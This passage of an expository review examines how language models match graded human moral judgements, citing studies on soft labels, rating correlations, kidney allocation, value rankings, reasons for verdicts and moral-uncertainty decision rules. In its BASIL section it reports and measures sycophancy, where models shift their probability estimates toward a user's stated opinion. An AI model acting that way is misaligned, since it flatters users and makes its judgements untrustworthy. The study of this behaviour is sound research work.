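|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
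| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |

All three improved, but giving every action a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693, and two of the three were still worse than that after training. RoBERTa, which is much smaller, had scored 0.577 on the pairs with majority labels alone. That comparison isn't quite fair, because Lourie and colleagues calibrated RoBERTa, and temperature scaling would have brought all three larger models to 0.693 or below. But calibration alone would not bring them close to 0.577.

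Senthilkumar and colleagues didn't train any models on majority labels, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of graded labels. Any training on the pairs might have helped, if only by teaching the models the format of the question. They also reduced the five verdicts on the Reddit stories to "right" and "wrong", which made the task easier than the one RoBERTa was scored on. Their models' scores on the stories (0.601 to 0.665 after training) therefore aren't directly comparable with RoBERTa's 1.046.

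One of their main claims is that Mistral performed on a par with GPT-4o after training, but they report Mistral's cross-entropy inconsistently. GPT-4o's cross-entropy on the pairs was 0.669. The text gives Mistral's as 0.6699, which would support the claim, but the results table gives 0.6999. The percentage change in the table fits 0.6999, so 0.6699 is probably a misprint.

### Competitions without a control

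Leonardelli and colleagues organised the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, which drew a wide range of newer methods. One task was to predict the distribution of people's answers, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. Fifteen teams entered systems for at least one of four datasets, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The 2023 edition used material closer to morality, such as hate speech and misogyny.

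The best systems learned something about disagreement. On sarcasm, the winning system's predicted rating distributions were an average distance of 0.746 from the actual ones, compared with 1.170 for predicting the most common distribution for every item. But the organisers' only baselines were random answers and the most common answer. Without a model trained on majority labels for comparison, the results don't show how much the systems gained from using the votes. A graded target also doesn't guarantee a good model, since two systems designed to predict soft labels did worse on sarcasm than the most common distribution.

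The top three teams all predicted individual annotators' answers, then combined them into a soft label. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that came second. It gives a large language model examples of one annotator's past answers and prompts it to predict that annotator's next answer. The team also tried training RoBERTa directly on the distributions of answers, and considers that approach promising for soft labels.

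Predicting each annotator's label first had worked less well on moral tweets. Ren and colleagues blamed gaps in their data, since each annotator had labelled only about a seventh of the tweets on average. Two of the competition's four datasets had no such gaps, because the same four people judged every item. The other two had hundreds of annotators, and the winning team still came first or tied for first on both, so the approach can work despite gaps.

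Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well models predict the judgments of new people. A model needs to do that to predict how a wider public would judge an act.

For today's chatbots, the most relevant comparison would be in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model which answers people prefer. Xu, Santosh and Plank point out in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the datasets for this stage routinely merge several people's annotations into one label. Where developers have thrown the original votes away, researchers would have to collect new ones before they could train chatbots on each kind of label and compare the results.

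## How well do language models match graded human judgements, and what do binary scores miss?

Even when developers have discarded the votes behind a chatbot's training data, researchers can compare the model's moral judgements with people's. The usual test counts how often the model's verdict matches the majority label. A model can therefore get a perfect score while rating queue-jumping as harshly as murder, if most people call both wrong. With graded labels, researchers can run stricter tests that check a model's average ratings, how it ranks acts, how its answers vary when a question is repeated, and whether its answers are consistent with one another.

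### Ratings that correlate but don't match

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, closely matched people in rating 464 scenarios from psychology studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to harming another person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives the correlation between the model's ratings and people's as 0.95.

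A correlation of 1 means that two sets of ratings, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line. The line can have any slope, so ratings can correlate perfectly and still be far too extreme. In this invented example, people and a model rate five acts from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical):

| Act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Returning a lost wallet | 2 | 4 |
| Holding a door open | 1 | 2 |
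| Taking a walk | 0 | 0 |
| Jumping a queue | −1 | −2 |
| Cheating in an exam | −2 | −4 |

The correlation is 1, but the model's ratings are twice as extreme as people's, and the average gap is 1.2 points. A binary score doesn't show this either, because the same two acts fall below zero for people and for the model. The model rates queue-jumping at −2, which is the rating people give to cheating in an exam. A school that based its punishments on the model's ratings would punish queue-jumping too harshly.

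Matthew Grizzard and colleagues found much the same pattern in two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. They compared the models' predictions with the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that the correlations were high, but that predictions and ratings clearly differed for 52 of the situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

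One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings took 57 different values. Averaging probably explains some of that difference, since the mean of hundreds of ratings can be 3.27 even if every rater chooses a whole number. It is more worrying that the models gave identical scores to situations that people saw as very different.

A high correlation also means less when every scenario is clearly good or clearly bad. Schröder and colleagues reused 30 of Dillion's scenarios with 374 US participants and four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.97 to 0.99. But on the scale from −4 to 4, every average rating was above 2.3 or below −1.9. Replacing every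 good act's rating with 1 and every bad act's with −1 still gives a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings, so a model could earn a near-perfect correlation on this set just by telling good acts from bad ones.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings were too extreme here as well. They were further from zero than people's ratings for 29 of the 30 scenarios. On average, they were 3.77 points from zero, compared with 2.88 for people's.

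Schröder and colleagues also changed a few words in each scenario to give it a different meaning, and had some of the participants rate the new versions instead. Here are three of the changes, with the average ratings before and after:

| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
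| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

On average, the new wording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.42. Llama and Centaur came closer to people, with shifts of 1.18 and 1.25 points. The correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. Some of this fall is expected because people's ratings of the reworded acts cover a narrower range, which tends to lower a correlation. But the average gap between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's also roughly tripled, from 0.89 to 2.78 points.

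Schröder and colleagues take this as evidence that language models generalise to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning. Some of their rewordings are absurd, such as helping an elderly neighbour paint his dog, though the instructions given to both participants and models warned of strange behaviour. All four models are also old, and newer ones may be much better at detecting a changed word.

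### Getting the order right

A correlation across a whole dataset mostly reflects large differences, such as the one between rescuing a kitten and shaking a baby. *MM-SCALE* includes a harder test, in which a model must rank several actions that could take place in the same picture. One picture shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place. Raters found it neutral to accept an opened bottle of water from the stranger, but clearly harmful to pressure someone into drinking from one.

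The developers tested three small open models (LLaVA-OneVision 7B, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and Qwen3-VL 8B) and three larger commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All six scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on normalised discounted cumulative gain, a common ranking measure on which a perfect order scores 1.

These scores are less impressive than they sound, because even a random ranking can score close to 1. In its simplest form, the measure divides each action's human rating by a number that grows with the action's position in the model's ranking: 1 for first place, about 1.58 for second and 2 for third. It adds up the results and divides the total by the total for the perfect order. Suppose people rate three actions 4, 3 and 2. The perfect order has a total of 4 + 1.89 + 1 = 6.89, and the exact reverse has a total of 2 + 1.89 + 2 = 5.89, so the reverse order scores 0.85. A model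 that ranked these three actions at random would score 0.93 on average. Other forms of the measure put more weight on the top places and give lower scores to poor rankings.

The developers therefore also counted how often a model put two actions for the same picture in the right order. They used only pairs whose average human ratings differed by at least one point out of five. The models got between 53% and 62% of these pairs right, compared with 50% for guessing. The larger models weren't clearly better. Qwen3-VL with step-by-step reasoning got the highest score. Claude Opus 4.7, also with step-by-step reasoning, scored too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

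In many of the models' failures, the model may have rated the two items equally rather than put them in the wrong order. The models had to answer in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and a tied pair earned half a point. A model that tied 60% of the pairs and ordered three-quarters of the others correctly would score 60%. Step-by-step reasoning made ties more common because it concentrated the ratings on fewer values.

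People did better, even though they have to use the same whole numbers. A rater agreed with the order implied by the other two raters 71.8% of the time. Leaving out the scenarios on which raters disagreed most raised this to 79.9%, but the best model reached only 66.4% on the same subset. Disagreement between people therefore doesn't explain the models' low scores.

This is partly because the models had difficulty using the pictures. They did worse on pairs in which people had relied on different evidence for the two actions, and performed close to chance when one judgement depended on the picture and the other on the picture and text together. Removing the picture often left a model's rating unchanged, even when its explanation seemed to rely on what the picture showed. The models might order these actions better if a written description supplied the relevant details.

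### Do models divide as people do?

Average ratings and orderings don't show how divided people are. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce that division. They collected 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from the Reddit forum that Scruples is based on. Each verdict they kept is binary ("acceptable" or "unacceptable"), so the graded label comes only from combining a dilemma's verdicts into a share.

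Models may have seen these stories in training, so Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell each one in neutral language. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that GPT-4o-mini never identified as coming from the forum. They then put each dilemma to a model as many times as it had human verdicts. If *h* is the share of people who call the act acceptable and *m* is the share of the model's answers that do, the mismatch is

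Δ = |*h* − *m*|.

If 60% of people and 95% of a model's answers call an act acceptable, the difference (Δ) is 0.35, even though the majority label is "acceptable" for both.

The average mismatch was 0.25 for the best OpenAI models tested (GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini) and 0.28 for Claude models. A "council" that pooled answers from all ten models did best, with 0.22. Asking models to answer as people of different ages and genders, in proportions matching the forum's users, didn't improve on the OpenAI models' plain answers.

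The match was good when at least nine people in ten agreed, and got worse as agreement fell. On the most evenly split dilemmas, Δ was about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council. Chance accounts for only part of this mismatch. With about 32 human verdicts and 32 model answers per dilemma, even a model that perfectly matched an evenly divided public would be off by about 0.10 on average. A mismatch of 0.34 on a 50/50 dilemma means the model gives one verdict about 84% of the time. In an earlier version of the paper, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025) remark that when models defaulted to one verdict, it was usually "acceptable".

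The overall averages are also little or no better than two crude strategies would achieve. The earlier version describes the dilemmas as almost evenly spread over levels of agreement from 50% to 100%. If that also holds for the final set, a model that always gave the majority's verdict would have an average mismatch of about 0.25, because it would be off by nearly 0.5 on the most divided dilemmas and by almost nothing on the unanimous ones. A model that answered at random would also average about 0.25, but its largest errors would be on the unanimous dilemmas and its smallest on the most divided ones. Only the council has a lower average mismatch, and the difference is small.

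Russo and colleagues tried to improve the match by giving the model a different set of values to consider each time, drawn from those people mention when they discuss the same topic. They report that this improved alignment by 64.3%. Another approach would be to ask a model what share of people would call an act acceptable. A model could predict that share well and still give the same verdict every time someone asks for its own judgement.

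### Giving a kidney to one of two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked language models which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People had already answered the same 14 questions in an earlier study. Some critics think it is unfair to compare one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues reply that a single model may advise many people, so the spread of its answers matters whether or not we think of the model as a population.

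About 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority. Eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, answered each question 60 times and departed from their usual choice only 0.2% to 6.2% of the time. Some models followed much simpler rules than people did. In a related set of comparisons, people generally favoured younger patients but could choose an older one if the younger patient drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever the other facts.

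The models matched people well when one patient was better placed in every respect. More than 90% of people usually agreed in these cases. When the considerations conflicted, most of the models often sided with the minority. A test made up mainly of one-sided cases would therefore make the models look much more like people than they are.

In another version, the models and people could choose to flip a coin. This measures each person's indecision, not disagreement between people. People chose the coin fairly often, while models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but still much less than people. Rewording the option, for instance as "Both patients deserve the kidney", made little difference for most models.

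Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 65.8% of new decisions correctly when the coin was an option, up from 45.2%. The fine-tuned models also began to choose the coin, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had made a definite choice, and the models missed more than three-quarters of people's coin flips.

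The evidence for Dickerson and colleagues' conclusion that the models failed to learn when indecision is appropriate is weaker than it looks. If people flipped the coin in a random 30% of cases, and a model also flipped it in a random 30%, only 30% of the model's flips would coincide with a person's. The other 70% would count as misplaced, although the model's probabilities were perfect. A decision tree, a simple model that Dickerson and colleagues fitted to the same data, got 64.4% of the decisions right, which suggests that the patients' details may not allow much better predictions. Cross-entropy would be a fairer test, because it would show whether a model gives the coin a higher probability in cases where more people choose it.

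### Estimating a model's choice probabilities

All these comparisons need an estimate of how likely a model is to give each answer. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, describe a method for their 2023 survey MoralChoice. It has 687 scenarios in which one action is clearly better, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. The method works as follows:

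1. Write each question in three formats, and present the two actions in both orders, which gives six forms.
2. Sample several answers to each form, with the model's randomness switched on, and work out which action each answer supports.
3. Take the share of answers that support an action as its probability for that form.
4. Average these probabilities over the six forms.

Sampling is necessary because some companies don't reveal the probabilities that their models compute. The averaging is meant to remove the effect of wording, but it can hide two very different kinds of uncertainty. Here are two invented models that both have a probability of 0.5 for telling the white lie:

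| | Probability in each of the six forms | Average entropy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided model | 0.5 in all six | 1 | 1 |
| Wording-driven model | 1 in three forms, 0 in the other three | 0 | 0 |

Entropy, which here ranges from 0 to 1, measures how uncertain the model is within a single question form. Consistency is 1 minus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each form's probabilities and the average probabilities across all forms. The second model gives a firm answer every time, but its answer depends entirely on how the question is asked.

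Scherrer and colleagues surveyed 28 models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. Most chose the sensible action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones. Some were uncertain even in clear cases, partly because their answers changed with the wording. In ambiguous cases, some models had firm preferences, and the closed commercial models tended to agree with one another. The ambiguous scenarios are labelled with the moral rules each action breaks but not with people's votes on what to do, so a probability of 0.5 shows that a model is undecided but doesn't show whether people are.

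### Changing a probability in the light of new facts

Researchers can test whether a model's probabilities fit together without knowing what people think. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, ask a model how probable it is that an act is moral, then add a fact and ask again. They compare the second answer with the one that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own estimates:

P(moral | fact) = P(fact | moral) × P(moral) / [P(fact | moral) × P(moral) + P(fact | not moral) × P(not moral)].

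Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 that an act is moral, and gives a new fact a probability of 0.6 if the act is moral and 0.3 if it isn't. These estimates imply that, once the fact is known, the probability that the act is moral should be 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.18), or about 0.57. Changing the answer to 0.80 would be too large an update, and changing it to 0.45 would be too small.

Atwell and colleagues tested six models on moral judgements and on predicting how a conversation will end and whether a culture will accept some behaviour. Across all three tasks, the typical error (the root mean square) ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.27. These errors are large on a scale from 0 to 1, and they depend on how one asks for the probability. GPT-4o-mini's error rose to 0.42 when it was asked how many times out of ten it would call the statement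 true.

Models may fail the moral task for a reason other than faulty updating. The method needs answers to questions such as "If this act is moral, how likely is it that the owner had given permission?" Many people would find this question baffling, since permission helps to make the act moral. A model might respond sensibly to the new fact and still fail the test because it answered this question poorly.

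*BASIL* mainly measures sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. An opinion can be evidence, so a model that changes its probability after hearing one isn't necessarily sycophantic. Atwell and colleagues therefore compared "I believe" with the same belief attributed to a named third person. The user's opinion shifted GPT-4o-mini's answers by 0.40 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 60%. A third person's opinion shifted them by 0.32, so most of the effect didn't depend on who held the opinion. For Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model in that comparison, the user's opinion raised a probability of 50% to about 76%, while a third person's had almost no effect. Training models to follow Bayes' rule reduced their errors.

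A model can pass this kind of test and still have terrible moral views, because Bayes' rule only governs how probabilities should change. The model could start with a probability of 0.99 that cruelty is fine.

### Can a model's answers be put in order?

Degrees of wrongness also require a consistent order. If a model judges that A is worse than B, B is worse than C, and C is worse than A, no set of scores can represent its judgements. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for such cycles. They used one-sentence descriptions of wrongs that each violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical wellbeing. They sorted these into six groups by severity and asked the models which wrong was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs within a group. They presented every pair in both orders, giving 12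 sets of 21 choices for each model.

The models had to answer "1" or "2", so Wasson and colleagues could read the probability of each choice from the model's predictions for its first word, without sampling. This excluded Claude, which doesn't make these probabilities available, and meant that they had to switch off the models' step-by-step reasoning. They applied three standards to each set:

| Standard | Sets that met it, out of 60 |
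|---|---|
| One order exists, and the model follows it with a probability of at least 0.5 for every pair | 36 |
| One order exists, and the model follows it with a probability of at least 0.9 for every pair | 8 |
| The probabilities could come from a mixture of several orders | 13 |

GPT-5.2 met the first standard in 10 of its 12 sets and the second in 6. DeepSeek V3.2 met the first in 9 sets but never the second. The other models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick.

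Wasson and colleagues describe the order in these choices as partial and unstable, but 36 out of 60 is much better than chance. Seven acts have 5,040 possible orders, while 21 choices can come out in about 2.1 million ways, so random choices would be free of cycles only 0.24% of the time. The test is also strict, because when two acts are nearly tied, a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.51 can be enough to create a cycle. The 0.9 standard is even harder to justify as a test of coherence, since the acts in each group were meant to be similarly severe and a sensible judge would often be less than 90% sure which was worse.

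The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. In 26 of 30 cases, swapping the first and second descriptions in every pair changed the ranking or the pattern of cycles. Some of these changes may again come from near-ties, but one of Grok's rankings almost completely reversed. Violating care for physical wellbeing ranked as the worst wrong in the group under one order and second from the bottom under the other.

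When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at or near the bottom. Most people in an earlier study ranked the same two violations first and last. But the average rankings matched none of the individual sets. MoralChoice also averages over different presentations, so its probabilities are best read alongside its consistency score. Averaging over only the two presentation orders would be easier to defend, since it can cancel out a bias toward the first option. Averaging over different acts can produce a ranking that the model doesn't give for any individual set of acts.

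### The same verdict for different reasons

A model could match every human verdict, binary or graded, and still differ from people on why an act is wrong. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) had three people judge each of 500 items chosen from the ETHICS dataset and give their reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 did the same. Each model matched the majority label 88% to 89% of the time.

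Their reasons matched less well. For some items, people and models could select any of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles that both selected by the number that either selected. If one judge picks harm and respect and another picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. Here are the average overlaps:

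| Type of item | Between two people | Between a person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday acts | 0.420 | 0.350 |
| Excuses for not doing a duty | 0.265 | 0.235 |

People hardly agreed with one another about the principles, and models differed from people only slightly more than people differed from each other. These overlaps alone would therefore be weak evidence that models judge on different grounds.

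The stronger evidence is that people and models consistently classified bad excuses differently. In one item, somebody asks a driver, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected the excuse. Two of the three people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't affect whether one must pay the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant" (37.9%), while the three commercial models most often chose "morally wrong" (57.0%). The models also mentioned promises much less than people did.

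Russo and colleagues also found that models gave a narrower range of reasons than people. They used software to identify the values in people's and models' explanations of their verdicts on the Reddit dilemmas. The models' ten most common values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists, so the models mostly cited the values that people also cited most often.

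In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that the field pays too much attention to verdicts. They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one assess verdicts, in formats that range from right-or-wrong to rating scales, and 75% compare them with a reference answer. Only 48% ask models to justify their verdicts, and only 15% check whether a verdict is reasonable rather than whether it matches the reference. Nearly all the papers give models neat scenarios that already pick out the morally relevant facts. A model can rate such a scenario accurately without being able to notice the same facts in a long, messy conversation.

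Using a vote share instead of a majority label as the reference answer partly addresses this criticism, because minority views no longer count as mistakes. But a vote share doesn't show which views are reasonable, or whether a model's answer is based on good reasons.

Reasons are harder to score than verdicts, and a model's explanation may not reflect what produced its answer, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing verdicts on carefully chosen cases can help. Someone who objects to cutting off an elder's beard because it humiliates him should change their rating when the purpose is to shave him, as participants did in Schröder and colleagues' study. The driver's excuse could likewise be changed to "No because I borrowed this car". A judge who thinks the excuse is irrelevant should still reject it, but one who objected only to the theft no longer has a reason to reject it.

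## How should a degree or a probability of wrongness guide a choice?

Moral judgements can be graded finely, but a person acting on one must usually either do the act or not do it. How a graded verdict should affect that choice depends on what the number measures. Suppose a nurse is thinking of telling a frightened patient a comforting lie, and puts its wrongness at 0.4. If that is her credence that the lie is wrong, she can try to find out more by asking a colleague or putting off her answer, and she should consider how bad the lie would be if it were wrong. If she is instead certain that the lie is wrong to degree 0.4, as a gradualist could be, further inquiry won't change that. The lie will still be partly wrong, and she may owe the patient an explanation afterwards.

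### Following the most probable view

The simplest rule for acting on credences, called My Favourite Theory, is to do whatever is permissible on the moral theory you find most probable. Gustafsson (2022) remarks in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people already do this, calling themselves Kantians or utilitarians and trying to act accordingly. Gustafsson once defended the rule but now rejects it.

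One objection is that the rule's verdict depends on how we count theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Tracy, who can produce either a large benefit that is unequally shared or a slightly smaller one that is equally shared. She has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism, which favours the larger benefit, and 0.98 in prioritarianism, on which benefits to worse-off people count for more. But she isn't sure how much more, so she divides the 0.98 among 98 versions of prioritarianism, giving each 0.01. Utilitarianism is therefore her favourite theory, and under the rule she must choose the unequal distribution although she is 98% sure that it is wrong. Gustafsson doesn't think this objection is decisive. He argues that if the 98 versions belong together, there must be a principled way to group theories, and a follower of the rule can use it.

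A second rule avoids Tracy's problem by looking at options instead of theories. Under My Favourite Option, you choose whatever is most likely to be permissible. Lockhart considered this rule in 2000 but rejected it. Like the first rule, it ignores how wrong an act would be. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' examples, Susan has some medicine to allocate and is evenly split on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally:

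| Option | If the chimpanzee's welfare doesn't matter | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | permissible | extremely wrong |
| B | slightly wrong | slightly wrong |
| C | extremely wrong | permissible |

Both rules allow A and C and exclude B, but B looks like the sensible choice because A and C each carry a 50% risk of doing something terrible. Susan should therefore choose the one option she is certain is wrong. A model that output only the probability of wrongness would give A, B and C values of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and so would rank B last.

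Some philosophers think that a conscientious person never knowingly does wrong. MacAskill and colleagues reply that such a person never knowingly does wrong when she has another option she believes to be right. Susan has no option she believes to be right.

### Weighing probabilities by what is at stake

MacAskill and colleagues recommend maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Lockhart had proposed a variant of this. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is its average across moral theories, weighted by credence:

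expected choiceworthiness = *p*₁ × *c*₁ + *p*₂ × *c*₂ + …,

where *p*₁ is the credence in the first theory and *c*₁ is how choiceworthy the option is if that theory is true.

Sophie, another of their characters, is deciding whether to order chicken. To use invented numbers, suppose she is 90% confident that eating chicken is fine, in which case it is slightly better than the vegetarian dish because she enjoys it more. She is 10% confident that it is a grave wrong.

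| | Credence | Chicken | Vegetarian dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating chicken is fine | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Eating chicken is gravely wrong | 0.1 | −50 | 0 |

The chicken has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4.1, so Sophie should order the vegetarian dish, even though she thinks the chicken is very probably both permissible and slightly better. The two meals would tie if the wrong were nine times as weighty as the benefit. If it were only five times as weighty, the chicken would have the higher expected choiceworthiness, at 0.4.

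This is how people commonly reason about ordinary risks, and MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral risks are no different. It can't matter that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π couldn't have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. Sophie may not know whether she is unsure what chickens can experience or unsure which experiences matter morally, and it would be strange if she had to settle which before deciding what to order.

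Gustafsson gives a different argument against following the favourite theory. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories and about to read a paper that will raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, though you don't know which. You will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 on both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 on the theory you have come to prefer and 1 on the other. Under My Favourite Theory, you take the risky option either way. If the first theory is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper will raise your credence in it, so the expected value of this plan is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected value is the same if the second theory is true. Always taking the safe option is worth 4 on both theories, so following My Favourite Theory commits you to a plan that is worse on both. My Favourite Option has the same problem.

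Not everyone accepts that credences in moral theories should affect what we do. Brian Weatherson describes Bob, who could stop at an art gallery on his way home. Bob won't enjoy the art, and he doubts that looking at beautiful things is good for people who don't enjoy it, though he isn't certain. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, even if he would give up nothing by visiting. MacAskill and colleagues suspect that we don't really believe he would give up nothing, since he could be enjoying himself elsewhere. They think that if Bob had two equally long routes home and only one passed great architecture, he should take that one. That seems right, but it is a weak test because nothing important depends on the choice.

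### Are the stakes on one scale?

The 1 and the −50 in Sophie's table come from different moral views, and it isn't obvious that we can compare them. A theory can determine how much worse one act is than another without determining how its units relate to a rival theory's. If we multiplied every number in one theory by ten, the theory would rank acts as before but count for ten times as much in the weighted average.

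Comparing even very similar theories can lead to extreme conclusions. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible, and average utilitarians want the highest wellbeing per person. Suppose we equate one unit of total wellbeing with one unit of average wellbeing, as may seem natural. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving everyone's wellbeing. Total wellbeing would double, a gain of billions of units, while the average would fall by a fraction of one person's wellbeing. Someone maximising expected choiceworthiness would have to support the policy unless they were more than 99.99999999% confident in the average view.

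Sceptics conclude that comparisons between theories are always or nearly always impossible. Others compare theories using only the structure of each, for instance by rescaling its numbers so that every theory has the same variance. MacAskill and colleagues recommend equal variance as a fallback for theories that we can't otherwise compare, because it gives each equal influence, but they don't think it shows how the stakes compare. Two theories could have the same structure but differ in how much everything matters, and equalising the variance would erase that difference.

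They also point out that some comparisons are easy. If two views agree about everything except whether animals have rights, saving a human life presumably matters equally on both, which provides a common unit for comparing them. To explain what makes such comparisons true, they propose that choiceworthiness is an absolute quantity, like mass. Two moral theories can assign different amounts of choiceworthiness to the same act, just as two physical theories can assign different masses to the same object.

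Gustafsson replies that the problem remains even if there is a universal scale. Many versions of utilitarianism would then rank acts identically but place them at different points on the scale, and the usual arguments for utilitarianism give us no reason to prefer one version to another. Still, he thinks that maximising may be the best rule available, because sticking to one exchange rate, however arbitrary, at least avoids plans that are worse on every theory. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues, more pessimistically, that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every theory of decision-making under moral uncertainty has pathological results.

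Expected choiceworthiness can also fail to guide a choice when a theory allows no trade-offs. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism, on which lying is better by 9.99 units, but has a 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If we represent the wrongness of lying on that theory as minus infinity, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, and Doug must let ten people die. But he should also have a tiny credence that failing to save them is infinitely wrong, so both options have an expected choiceworthiness of minus infinity and can't be ranked. MacAskill and colleagues note that infinite values cause the same trouble in ordinary decisions, such as whether to go to church in case there is a heaven. They also suggest treating absolutism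 as only a ranking of acts, with no distances between them, so that it doesn't automatically outweigh every other theory.

For many choices, a rough comparison is enough. Someone with a credence of 0.1 that an act is wrong needs to know only that the wrong would be well over nine times as weighty as the benefit, not whether it would be 40 or 60 times as weighty. If it might be anywhere from two to 20 times as weighty, the calculation can't settle the choice, and a precise-looking answer would be misleading.

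### Where should a classifier draw the line?

Software that screens messages for wrongdoing faces Sophie's problem thousands of times a day. Let *p* be the probability that a message is wrong, *M* the cost of missing a wrong and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Letting the message through has an expected cost of *p* × *M*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Blocking is cheaper when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means

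*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a wrong is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), and the software should block anything with a probability above 0.1. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad. How bad a miss is depends on how serious the wrong is, so one threshold won't suit both insults and death threats.

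Sometimes there is a third option, such as sending the message to a human reviewer. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 9 and a review has a loss of 0.3, and that the reviewer never makes mistakes. Letting the message through has the lowest expected loss when 9*p* is below 0.3, which means *p* is below about 0.03. Blocking has the lowest expected loss when 1 − *p* is below 0.3, which means *p* is above 0.7. Messages in between should go to the reviewer. The losses therefore determine the size of this grey area, which shrinks as the loss from a review increases.

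The formula needs a calibrated probability of the event that the choice depends on. A vote share of 0.1 is not a 10% chance that a message is wrong, for the reasons given in the discussion of Condorcet's jury theorem. The vote share would be the right number if the loss depended on how many readers disapproved. For example, if each reader who disapproves of a message costs a company nine times what it gains from each reader who doesn't, the company loses by publishing anything that more than a tenth of its readers would condemn. A mean rating isn't a probability either, so the formula can't justify a cut-off such as the 2.5 used with *MM-SCALE*.

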